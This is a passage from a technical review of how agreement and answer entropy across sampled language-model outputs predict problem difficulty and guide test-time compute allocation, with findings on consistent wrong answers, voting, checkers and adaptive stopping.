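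A simple formula based on which words appear in the problem can predict much of the human rating without a language model. It reached 0.72 to 0.74, presumably because harder contest questions use more advanced vocabulary. Coarse measurement partly explains the low scores for model difficulty. For gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, the success rate came from five attempts per problem, so it could take only six values. But the two Qwen models had 50 attempts per problem, and their probes still reached only 0.64.

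Activations can therefore contain good information about which problems students fail, even when the model solves them. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b wrote longer solutions to problems that students find hard, including many it could solve reliably. This makes solution length a better guide to human difficulty than to the model's chance of failing.

The gap widened as the model reasoned for longer. With gpt-oss-20b on its low reasoning setting, the probe's predictions of the model's own difficulty correlated at about 0.65 with the human ratings. On the high setting, the correlation fell to about 0.45. More reasoning lets the model solve many problems that students find hard, and its remaining failures follow the human difficulty ranking less closely.

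### Predicting how students will do

Zotos, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty*, compared models with professors on 112 true/false exam questions. The questions came from two University of Groningen courses, one on neural networks and one on machine learning. Three professors, none of whom had taught the courses, estimated what percentage of students would answer each question correctly. Gemini 2.5 got the same instructions. In a third approach, nine language models answered the questions, and a statistical model learned to predict the students' results from how uncertain they were. These are the rank correlations with the students' results:

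| Method | Neural networks | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Three professors | −0.01, −0.01, 0.21 | 0.06, 0.24, 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5, one question at a time | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Uncertainty of nine models, best method | 0.81 | 0.58 |

The results in the bottom row are impressive but uncertain. After setting questions aside for training, Zotos and colleagues had only 12 test questions for one course and 11 for the other. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 0.81 runs from about 0.4 to 0.95, and the interval for the 0.58 includes zero. The results also depended heavily on the statistical method. A random forest given the same uncertainty scores reached only 0.27 and 0.28. The best method's errors were about 15% smaller than those from predicting the average result for every question.

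This study also does not test answer entropy. Its two measures were the probability each model gave to its first token and how often the model chose the correct answer when the options were reordered. The second measure requires an answer key. The study is better evidence that experts are poor at guessing difficulty. All three professors had larger errors than a rule that always predicted the average, although the rule was given that average. Expert ratings are therefore a weak standard for judging a model.

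Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, using 21 models and four exams that real students had taken. They treated the models as a class of students and fitted a Rasch model to their right and wrong answers to estimate how hard each question was for them.

| Exam | Rank correlation with human difficulty | Hardest third for people that at least 90% of models solve |
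|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32.2% |

These correlations are low partly because the exams were too easy for the models. Nearly all the models solved about three quarters of the medical questions, which leaves little difference in difficulty to rank. Questions that were easy for people but that most models got wrong were rare, making up at most 1.3% of any exam.

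### Why the two come apart

Models and people may find different problems hard partly because some problems test knowledge more than insight. Many questions on the medical exam are hard for students because they depend on facts that few students remember, but a model trained on a large amount of medical text may know those facts. Mathematics depends more on finding a line of reasoning, and there the difficulty for models and people matched more closely, though still weakly.

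Memorisation can have a similar effect. Contest problems and their solutions are widely available online, so a model may have seen a level 5 problem in training and give the same answer every time. The model's answer entropy would then be zero on a problem that most students fail. To guard against this, Zotos and colleagues used unpublished exam questions, and Lee and colleagues chose DeepMath partly because it came out after the Qwen2.5 models.

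Conversely, entropy can be high on a long calculation that a person may find tedious but not difficult. A model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time completes a hundred steps without a mistake only about 61% of the time. Its mistakes would fall in different places from one attempt to the next and lead to different answers.

Some tasks are hard for models because of factors that have little to do with reasoning. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on word puzzles with rules about letters. People found the word "loll" 83.4% of the time, while the models missed it 98.3% of the time. The models agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard more than any of them agreed with people, although the two comparisons used different measures.

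### Whether matching people is the right goal

Human difficulty matters to someone designing an exam, but for someone allocating compute it is only a stand-in for how likely the model is to fail and whether more compute would help. A level 5 problem that the model always solves needs no extra samples, while a level 2 problem that it often gets wrong may need several.

The evidence favours measuring how hard a problem is for the model itself. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that a model's own success rate predicted the value of extra compute better than MATH's human difficulty levels did. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that, at every reasoning setting, their probe predicted the failures of a five-sample vote better than the human ratings did.

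Human ratings do have the advantage of staying the same when the model changes. Lugoloobi and Russell followed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through further training on mathematics. Their probe for human difficulty improved as the model did, while their probe for difficulty derived from other models' results got worse. A success rate measured on one model may be a poor guide to the next. Measuring it again requires new samples and an answer key, whereas measuring answer entropy requires only new samples.

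MAgICoRe's classifier marked about 22 of every 68 hard problems as easy, which counts as an error against MATH's human-assigned difficulty levels. Skipping refinement on those problems was right if the model was already solving them, but wrong if it was giving the same wrong answer each time. MATH's levels can't distinguish the two cases, but comparing the classifier's labels with whether the model answered each problem correctly would.

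## When does agreement mislead?

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, a rule that allocates compute by disagreement treats the problem as easy and allocates no extra compute to it. The rule also wastes compute when answers vary because the question is ambiguous or because a program parsed them incorrectly.

### The same wrong answer every time

A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that a model gives in every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors by taking a model's greedy answer and drawing fifteen more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They counted an error as self-consistent only if all sixteen answers meant the same thing.

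This definition is strict. Even a model that gives a particular wrong answer 95% of the time will repeat it in all fifteen samples only about 46% of the time. Two samples agree on a wrong answer much more often. If the model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, two samples will both land on it 36% of the time, while fifteen will almost certainly include a different answer. Self-consistent errors are therefore the cases of false agreement that extra sampling is unlikely to expose.

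Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of all errors as model size increased.

How often samples agree on a wrong answer depends on the model and the questions. In the tests by Arana and colleagues, which used mostly easy prompts, 9.5% of unanimous answers were wrong. The rate is much higher on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 members of a graduate computing course drew from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, and ran a smaller test on Claude models. In *When Self-Consistency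 Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question from two small open models.

| Model on GPQA | High agreement means | Share of those answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | at least 40 of 50 samples | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | at least 40 of 50 samples | 39% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, told to reason first | at least 40 of 50 samples | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | at least 8 of 10 samples | 36% |
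| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | at least 8 of 10 samples | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | highest-agreement group | 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | highest-agreement group | 71.4% |

The Claude figures come from only 48 questions, and Ding suspects that a few GPQA questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. Still, the more consistent model was not more accurate in either family. GPT-4.1 had higher average agreement than GPT-4.1-mini on the same questions (89% against 82%), but its majority answers were right slightly less often (48% against 52%).

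Samples sometimes agree on a multiple-choice answer more because of the option's position than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer kept the same content across the different orders on only 35% of the questions. Shuffling the options between samples would turn this false agreement into visible disagreement, with almost no extra computation.

Other repeated errors come from a plausible but mistaken belief. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on the results of real policies, some of them counter-intuitive. One of the hardest cases came from a well-known study, which found that fining parents for lateness at daycare centres made more of them late. Voting over ten samples raised accuracy on one group of counter-intuitive cases only from 69% to 71.9%, because the models kept making the same mistake.

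Tan and colleagues also tested four ways of detecting errors: measuring the probability of the answer's tokens, asking the model whether its answer is true, measuring semantic entropy, and training a probe on the model's activations. The table gives the average AUROC over four models and two question sets, with each probe trained on one set and tested on the other.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
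|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.754 | 0.563 |
| Asking the model | 0.788 | 0.664 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.463 |
| Probe | 0.886 | 0.749 |
| Probe plus a second model's activations | 0.922 | 0.828 |

The poor result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition. A self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero, so at best it gets the same score as a correct answer. The other rows are more informative because those detectors lost accuracy even though they don't depend on counting answers.

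### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Reasoning models also differ from other models in their training, so an ordinary comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem with Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning users can switch on or off without changing its weights. He tested the 8B and 32B versions both ways, along with four other models. The problems came from five sets, and each of the eight set-ups answered all 1,171 of them eight times, for 74,944 samples.

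Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, are identical. If n samples are wrong and n(a) of them give answer a, this collision index is

C = Σ n(a)(n(a) − 1) / n(n − 1)

With six wrong samples, of which four match and the other two are each different, C is 12/30, or 0.4. It is 1 if all six match and 0 if none do. Switching reasoning on raised the average in all ten comparisons (MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options):

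| Problem set | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The reasoning versions make fewer errors, so these averages cover different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both versions gave at least two wrong answers. The index rose in all nine comparisons that still had enough problems, by a median of 0.124. Most of these differences are too imprecise to be convincing alone, so the evidence is their consistent direction. All nine comparisons involve only two sizes of one model.

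If a model never solves a problem, the collision index is the chance that two samples give the same wrong answer and a two-sample rule treats the problem as easy. With reasoning on, that chance is roughly one in four or five on AIME, but about three in four on GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The rule is therefore much safer when the answer can be any of a thousand numbers than when it is one of a few letters.

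Reasoning offsets this by greatly reducing the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average over the ten comparisons. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of taking one closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. On problems where only a minority of samples were right, the vote still found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for non-reasoning models, but that difference may be due to chance.

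An engineer would most like to know how often all the samples repeat one wrong answer. Althoubi withdrew that measure because it depends on a model's accuracy as well as on how similar its errors are, so it is unclear whether reasoning makes agreement on a wrong answer more or less common overall. Ding's results suggest less common for GPT-4.1-mini, where asking for reasoning cut the share of high-agreement answers that were wrong from 39% to 28%.

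This matters because the strongest current models all reason before answering. They make fewer mistakes, but disagreement probably reveals a smaller share of those that remain. Agreement is still generally a good signal. For Qwen3-8B, its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.918 on MATH-500 with reasoning on and 0.952 with it off, and 0.805 and 0.869 on the other sets.

Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to confident votes on eight models and five problem sets, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, and was right in 56.3% of the remaining cases. For Qwen3-8B, after controlling for five other signals, a high probability on the final answer was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with errors when it was on. Weighting may still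 save samples, since *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports that an earlier method called CISC matched or beat plain voting with fewer of them.

Agreement is weaker evidence when it comes from one unfinished solution. Some methods interrupt a reasoning model at intervals, ask for its current answer, and stop once the answer no longer changes. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examined 134 cases in which such checks agreed on a wrong answer. The model had settled on that answer in only 24.6% of them. In 56.7% it had not reached a conclusion, so it might have found the right answer if it had continued. The remaining 18.7% came from the format of the check.

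### Post-training and confident errors

Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, may also lead models to repeat their mistakes. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five models before and after post-training on 22,267 short factual questions. They called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. Confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common after post-training.

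Those multiples exaggerate the loss of reliability, because post-training made models more confident about correct answers too. Huang and colleagues followed one version of LLaMA-3.1-8B through each stage. The last column of this table is calculated from the other two:

| Latest training stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% |
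| Imitating example answers | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% |
| Learning from preferences | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% |
| Rewards for checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% |

Confident errors rose almost fourteenfold, but the share of confident answers that were wrong only tripled. The paper's counts also conflict. For Qwen3-8B, one table shows confident errors rising from 50 to 1,768, and another shows them rising from 92 to 924.

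Huang and colleagues tested whether agreement over ten samples could separate 500 confident errors from 500 confident correct answers. Agreement barely beat chance, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. About 70% of the confident errors persisted when the models answered again.

This is a hard test for agreement because it includes only confident answers. A model will usually repeat an answer to which it gives such a high probability, so agreement varies little among these answers. The test also leaves out hesitant errors, which agreement catches best. Althoubi's much higher scores cover all answers and come from reasoning problems instead of factual recall. The two results are compatible because agreement helps separate confident answers from hesitant ones but gives little information about which confident answers are right.

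### Ways to catch false agreement

The best-supported remedy is to ask a different model, because models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Disagreement between models was the best guide to errors where a model agreed with itself, and it was most useful on tasks with a single correct answer.

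Different models can still share an error. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), four models from different developers answered each problem once. All four gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of MMLU-Pro problems, 3% of GPQA, 0.4% of MATH-500 and none of AIME. Liu attributes the high MMLU-Pro rate to its multiple-choice format, but GPQA is also multiple-choice, with fewer options, and its rate is much lower, so something else must contribute.

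Ding found more overlap. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both failed on 14 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 14, about twice as many as chance would predict. This is consistent with the 9.6% figure, which also counts questions that the second model got right and comes from questions without fixed options. The overlap makes agreement between two models weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions would be. Still, getting one answer from a second model takes little extra compute, and a mismatch can flag the problem for more work even though it doesn't show which model is right.

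Anyone with access to a model's activations can also use internal probes. On self-consistent errors, the probes that Tan and colleagues trained scored an average of 0.807 on the kind of question they were trained on and 0.749 on the other kind. Adding a second model's activations raised the 0.749 to 0.828. Token entropy, a simpler signal, scored 0.686 and 0.732 in the harsh test by Huang and colleagues, well above agreement but still far from reliable. MAgICoRe instead checks the majority answer with reward models.

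Drawing a minimum number of samples for every problem makes accidental agreement less likely. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, two samples will both contain it 36% of the time, but eight samples will all contain it less than 2% of the time. The minimum hardly helps when the model makes the same error almost every time. A wrong answer with a probability of 99% will appear in all eight samples 92% of the time.

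Bahuguna's experiment comes closest to testing such a minimum. His gate drew eight samples on every GPQA question, stopped if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.8% with the gate and 36.9% with 64 samples on every question, and the gate used 63% as many samples. The gate accepted many wrong answers, but more votes would rarely have corrected them. False agreement therefore does little harm when the only alternative is more sampling from the same model, but it matters more when a second model or a revision could have fixed the mistake.

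Raising the temperature is an easy way to reduce agreement among samples, but it seldom produces the right answer. In Mistral-7B, the share of confident errors that persisted fell from 68.4% at a temperature of 0.7 to 44.1% at 1.0. Even then, the correct answer appeared in only 12.4% of cases.

Having a person or a much stronger model check a random sample of unanimous answers would show how far to trust agreement on that kind of problem, but it wouldn't prevent agreement on wrong answers. If 10 of 100 audited answers are wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 6% and 17%. None of these studies tested audits as part of a system for allocating compute. An audit has to include answers that look right, but Huang and colleagues had people review only confident answers that a program had already marked wrong. The reviewers confirmed 493 of those 500 as real mistakes.

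### Disagreement without difficulty

A model's answers can also vary on an easy problem if the question is ambiguous. For example, the number of whole numbers between 2 and 8 is 5 if the endpoints don't count and 7 if they do. A model that chooses each reading half the time has an answer entropy of 0.69, the same as one that is guessing between two methods. More samples will show which reading the model gives more often, but not which one the user meant. As *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, a better model cannot remove uncertainty that comes from an unclear question.

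A clear question may also have several correct answers. A model asked for a prime number between 20 and 30 may answer 23 in some samples and 29 in others. The entropy is high even though every answer is correct, so extra compute is wasted.

Faulty answer extraction produces the same pattern. On GPQA, Gemma-3-12B gave something other than one of the four option letters in 7% of Althoubi's samples, often a number it had calculated. Before he removed such responses, one model appeared to give 20 different answers on a test with four options. Engineers can catch this easily by tracking how often extraction finds no valid answer and reading a few of the highest-entropy problems.

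The main remedy for ambiguity is to measure it separately. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes looking at the different readings of a question instead of its answers. The spread of answers adds no information about ambiguity when each reading leads reliably to its own answer, and it hides the ambiguity when two readings lead to the same answer. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) trains a classifier to recognise ambiguous questions from a model's activations and several measures of uncertainty. An allocation rule could use either method to decide when to ask the user for clarification instead of drawing more samples, although neither paper tests how much compute this would save. The saving would probably be small on competition mathematics, where each question is precise and has one answer, and larger on questions from ordinary users.

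## Which problems gain most from another sample?

Problems of middling difficulty usually gain most from another sample, and these are not always the ones with the highest answer entropy. A problem that the model nearly always solves has little left to gain, and on one that it almost never solves, the next sample will probably fail too. The gain also depends on how the system picks its final answer. One correct sample is enough if a checker can recognise it, but in a vote the correct answer needs more votes than any other.

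### When a checker can recognise the right answer

Suppose each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others. All m samples fail with probability (1 − p)^m, so the chance that at least one is correct, known as coverage, is 1 − (1 − p)^m. One more sample raises coverage only when the first m have failed and the new one succeeds, which gives a gain of

p(1 − p)^m

The derivative of this gain with respect to p is (1 − p)^(m−1) × [1 − (m + 1)p]. It is positive while p is below 1/(m + 1) and negative above, so the gain peaks at p = 1/(m + 1). After four samples, the best candidate for a fifth is a problem that the model solves one time in five:

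| Success chance p | Chance that four samples all fail | Gain from a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.082 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.0096 |

As samples accumulate, the largest gain from another sample shifts to harder problems, at p = 0.1 after nine samples and p = 0.01 after 99. That gain also shrinks, from 0.082 after four samples to 0.039 after nine and 0.004 after 99.

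*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) reaches nearly the same result by treating the number of samples as continuous. It defines a problem's hardness as −1/ln(1 − p), which is close to 1/p for hard problems, and the gain is greatest when hardness equals the number of samples drawn. The same formula implies that the gain shrinks more slowly for problems harder than this than for easier ones. A problem ten times harder still offers about a quarter of the maximum gain, while one ten times easier offers about a thousandth.

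An allocator can divide a budget by giving each sample in turn to the problem that would gain most from it. With twelve samples and three problems whose per-sample success chances are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.01, this procedure gives two samples to the first problem, ten to the second and none to the third, and solves 1.88 problems on average. Giving each problem four samples would solve 1.63 on average. The third problem would get its first sample only if the budget were at least seventeen samples.

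### Giving the hardest problems the most

Many published methods give harder problems more samples. In the example above, a rule that allocates in proportion to 1 − p would give the three problems one, five and six samples, and would do no better than uniform allocation.

*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) tested such rules by replaying stored samples from open models, with an average of sixteen attempts per problem. Every rule used the true success rates, so errors in estimating difficulty did not affect the results. The table shows how much coverage the best possible allocation adds over a uniform one, and how much of that gain two of the rules captured. The target rule gives each problem enough attempts for a 95% chance of success, up to a cap. CodeContests is a set of competitive programming problems.

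| Problems and model | Average success rate | Possible gain (points) | Target rule | Proportional to 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 8.4 | 0% | −1% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 7.4% | 6.0 | 2% | 2% |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 9.3% | 7.4 | 13% | 6% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 26.8% | 6.3 | 50% | 40% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 47.9% | 7.6 | 74% | 61% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 1.9 | 93% | 71% |

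The rules work on easy sets because sixteen attempts are enough to solve most of the problems, leaving only the harder ones. On hard sets, the rules spend samples on problems the model has almost no chance of solving within that budget. The models tested are old and mostly small, and Bae leaves open whether the gains would be as large for the strongest reasoning models. But "hard" here means that the budget is small relative to the model's success rate, so the same could happen with a strong model on difficult enough problems.

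Bae surveyed 221 papers on allocating compute and found at least 13 whose rules give the hardest problems the most attempts, even when those problems are hopeless. One of the 13, by Yeom and colleagues, describes a method that draws more samples as predicted answer entropy rises.

### Learning from failures

Nobody knows p in advance, but with a checker, each failure lowers the estimate of p. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is initially equally likely, the estimated chance that the next sample succeeds is 1/(m + 2) after m failures. That is 1/2 before any sample, 1/6 after four failures and 1/12 after ten. The next sample should therefore go to the unsolved problem with the fewest failures, which amounts to taking the unsolved problems in turn. In Bae's tests, no policy did noticeably better than this rotation unless it used information that distinguished the problems, such as a related model's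 past success rates on them.

The failed answers may help show which problems would gain most from another sample. If four samples give the same wrong answer, that answer probably has most of the probability, which leaves little for the correct one. The correct answer could be more likely when the four wrong answers all differ.

A checker that accepts wrong answers can undo the benefit. If p is 0.01 and the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, only about 17% of accepted answers are correct. On four hard problem sets, Bae found that accepting 2% of wrong answers cut the gain over simple rotation by about 40%, and accepting 5% almost erased it. Rejecting 20% of correct answers did little harm, because a problem whose correct answer is rejected stays in the pool for further attempts.

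### When a vote decides

Without a checker, extra samples can lower accuracy. Take a question with two possible answers, where each vote is correct with probability p. Going from three votes to five changes the result only if the score is 2–1 and both new votes go to the trailing answer. They rescue a losing correct answer with probability 3p(1 − p)² × p², and they overturn a winning one with probability 3p²(1 − p) × (1 − p)². The difference is

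3p²(1 − p)²(2p − 1)

which is positive only if p is above 1/2. At p = 0.6, the two extra votes raise accuracy from 0.648 to 0.683. At p = 0.4, they lower it from 0.352 to 0.317. Nguyen shows that the same threshold holds for every size of vote.

The entropy of a two-answer question is highest when p, the probability that a single sample is correct, is 0.5, but extra votes don't improve accuracy at that point. Going from three votes to five helps most at p ≈ 0.72, where it raises accuracy by 5.4 points, but it lowers accuracy by the same amount at p ≈ 0.28, which has equal entropy.

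*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) derives bounds on what additional votes can contribute across a whole set of yes/no questions, and notes that they can add little when calls are highly correlated. In the extreme case, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so additional votes do not change its accuracy.

With more than two possible answers, the correct one needs only more votes than any other, not a majority, so the result depends heavily on how the wrong answers are spread. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives the example of a pool of twenty responses, eight of them correct. A vote among nine responses from the pool is right 20.5% of the time if the other twelve all give the same wrong answer, and 97.8% of the time if they all give different ones. The entropy of the pool is 0.67 in the first case and 2.16 in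 the second, so voting works far better on the problem with higher entropy. Althoubi found that switching on reasoning makes wrong answers coincide more often, so a reasoning model will tend to be closer to the first case than a non-reasoning model with the same success rate.

### The same entropy, opposite results

The model from earlier that splits its answers 60/30/10 has an answer entropy of 0.90 whichever answer is correct. These are the results if the 60% answer is correct and if the 30% answer is:

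| Samples | Vote is right (60% answer correct) | Vote is right (30% answer correct) | Coverage (30% answer correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 68% | 25% | 66% |
| 5 | 75% | 22% | 83% |
| 25 | about 95% | about 5% | over 99.9% |

Entropy therefore cannot show whether more votes will help, because the two cases have identical answer distributions. A better estimator or a different threshold would not change this. Distinguishing the cases requires information from outside the votes, such as a checker's verdict or a reward model's score. With a checker, the second case almost always succeeds instead of almost always failing.

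Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, describe this split for whole problem sets. Coverage keeps rising with the number of samples until it includes every problem the model can ever solve. Voting accuracy instead approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct, and most of the change happens within a few dozen samples. Allocating votes by entropy can still improve accuracy on average if the most common answer is correct on enough of the high-entropy problems to outweigh the losses on the rest.

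### What averages hide

*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024), an early statement of the problem, analysed voting on mixtures of easy and hard questions. More calls raise accuracy on easy questions, where the chance p that a single call is correct is above 1/2, and lower it on hard ones, so average accuracy can rise and then fall as calls are added. This happens when the values of p for easy and hard questions add up to more than 1 and hard questions make up a large enough share of the mixture.

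For example, let half the questions have p = 0.85 and half have p = 0.4. Average accuracy is 62.5% with one call, about 64.6% with three or five, and 63.0% with nine, and it eventually falls to 50%. The easy questions get almost all their benefit from the first few votes, while the hard ones keep losing accuracy long afterwards. If the two values of p add up to less than 1 and hard questions are few enough, average accuracy falls at first and then rises.

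Bahuguna measured how voting changes accuracy on each of 198 GPQA questions. Voting over 64 samples instead of taking one lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The averages rose because a question that the model gets right 10% of the time can lose at most 10 points, while a question on which the correct answer leads narrowly can gain far more. The largest gains were 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama, and the largest losses were 47 and 46.

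Bahuguna estimated that using the answer key to choose the best number of votes for each question would improve on a single sample by roughly 10 to 14 points, after allowing for overfitting. But his agreement gate, described earlier, only matched the result of taking 64 votes on every question. Average token entropy was also a poor predictor of which questions voting would harm, with an AUROC of 0.631 for Qwen and 0.523 for Llama. The questions were very hard for these models, so the correct answer often got fewer votes than a wrong one.

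Nguyen's results on MATH500, an easier benchmark, also suggest that extra votes help the hardest problems less than some others. For all three models with a breakdown by level, his entropy rule gave the most samples to level 5 problems, the hardest group. But the largest improvement over uniform allocation came at level 2 for the two smaller models and at level 4 for Qwen2.5-7B. At level 5, often none of the samples contained the correct answer. The improvements differ by only a point or two between levels, and the groups contain just 43 to 134 problems, so it is uncertain exactly which level gains most.

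### Unequal chances of success

Bay and Yearick prove that putting a model's average success rate into the coverage formula always overstates what more attempts would achieve if problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model solves half the problems every time and the other half never. Its average success rate is 50%, so the formula predicts 75% coverage with two samples, but actual coverage stays at 50% however many samples the model draws.

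The error can be large. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed results on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems with human difficulty labels. Models released before September 2024 succeeded in 3.8% of attempts on the hard problems. If every attempt on every problem had that chance, ten attempts would solve about 32% of them, but the models solved 7.0%. A simulation that allowed for differences between models and between problems, but treated attempts as independent, still predicted 19.6%.

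A model would produce both observed figures if it solved 7% of the problems about 54% of the time and the rest never. Real success rates are surely less clear-cut, but most of the failures must have come from problems that the model had almost no chance of solving. This can happen even if the samples don't influence one another. Bay and Yearick measured almost no dependence between separate attempts at the same problem, and attribute the apparent correlation to differences between problems.

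Differences in difficulty also change how fast coverage approaches its limit. If every problem had the same chance of success, each additional sample would shrink the unsolved share by the same factor. Bay and Yearick show that if the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the unsolved share falls only as a power of the number of samples. With an exponent of one half, four times as many samples would only halve the unsolved share.

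On these hard programming problems, using a better model helped far more than making extra attempts. Models released from September 2024 onwards solved 27.6% in a single attempt, about four times the share that older models solved in ten. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, which also use more compute on each attempt.

### When attempts are too short

Some seemingly hopeless failures come from a limit on the length of each attempt, and raising that limit can fix them where drawing more short samples would not. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, varied the token limit for two small open models on MATH problems. The models made four attempts at each limit, starting from scratch each time, and the comparison excluded problems that a model could solve almost at once.

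Raising the token limit per attempt from 1,024 to 8,192 increased the share of problems that Ministral-3 3B solved from 0% to 79%, with 19% and 45% at the limits in between. Gemma-4 E4B solved 10–12% at every limit. Gemma therefore looked better at the shortest limit, although Ministral had much more to gain from additional compute. Even longer attempts might solve some of the problems Gemma still failed, but the results in the tested range don't suggest that they would.

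The formula p(1 − p)^m treats p as fixed, so it cannot show this difference. A problem that Ministral never solved in 1,024 tokens would have an estimated p of zero, so it would get no more samples under the formula, even if one longer attempt would probably succeed. Bulut also sorted all 89 problems by what limited each model, and the category was the same for both models on only 42. An engineer would therefore have to test the effect of longer attempts separately for each model.

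## How do sampling methods use the signal, and how much do they gain?

Some sampling methods stop drawing samples on a problem once its answers agree. Others fix the total number of samples for a batch and give more to problems whose answers still disagree, or predict before sampling which problems will need more. Compared with voting over forty samples, many of these methods use less than half as many samples with almost no loss of accuracy. When the total number of samples is the same as under uniform allocation, the gain in accuracy is modest. In the most direct test, it was about two points at four samples per problem and zero at sixteen.

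### Stopping early on each problem

Adaptive-Consistency, which Aggarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023, draws one sample at a time. After each sample it estimates the probability that the leading answer really is the model's most common one. To keep the calculation fast, it compares only the top two answers. Let v₁ and v₂ be their votes, and let x be the leader's share of the probability that the two answers hold between them. If every value of x is equally likely at the start, the votes turn this into a beta distribution, and the confidence in the leader is

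P(x > 1/2), where x follows Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1)

Sampling stops when this confidence passes 0.95, or after forty samples. If all the votes agree, the formula simplifies to 1 − (1/2)^(v₁ + 1), which is 0.94 after three samples and 0.97 after four, so four matching answers are enough. A single dissenting answer delays the stop to the seventh sample:

| Sample | Answer | Votes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
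| 1 | A | 1–0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | A | 2–0 | 0.88 |
| 3 | B | 2–1 | 0.69 |
| 4 | A | 3–1 | 0.81 |
| 5 | A | 4–1 | 0.89 |
| 6 | A | 5–1 | 0.94 |
| 7 | A | 6–1 | 0.96 |

The 0.95 is confidence that A would win a very large vote, not that A is correct.

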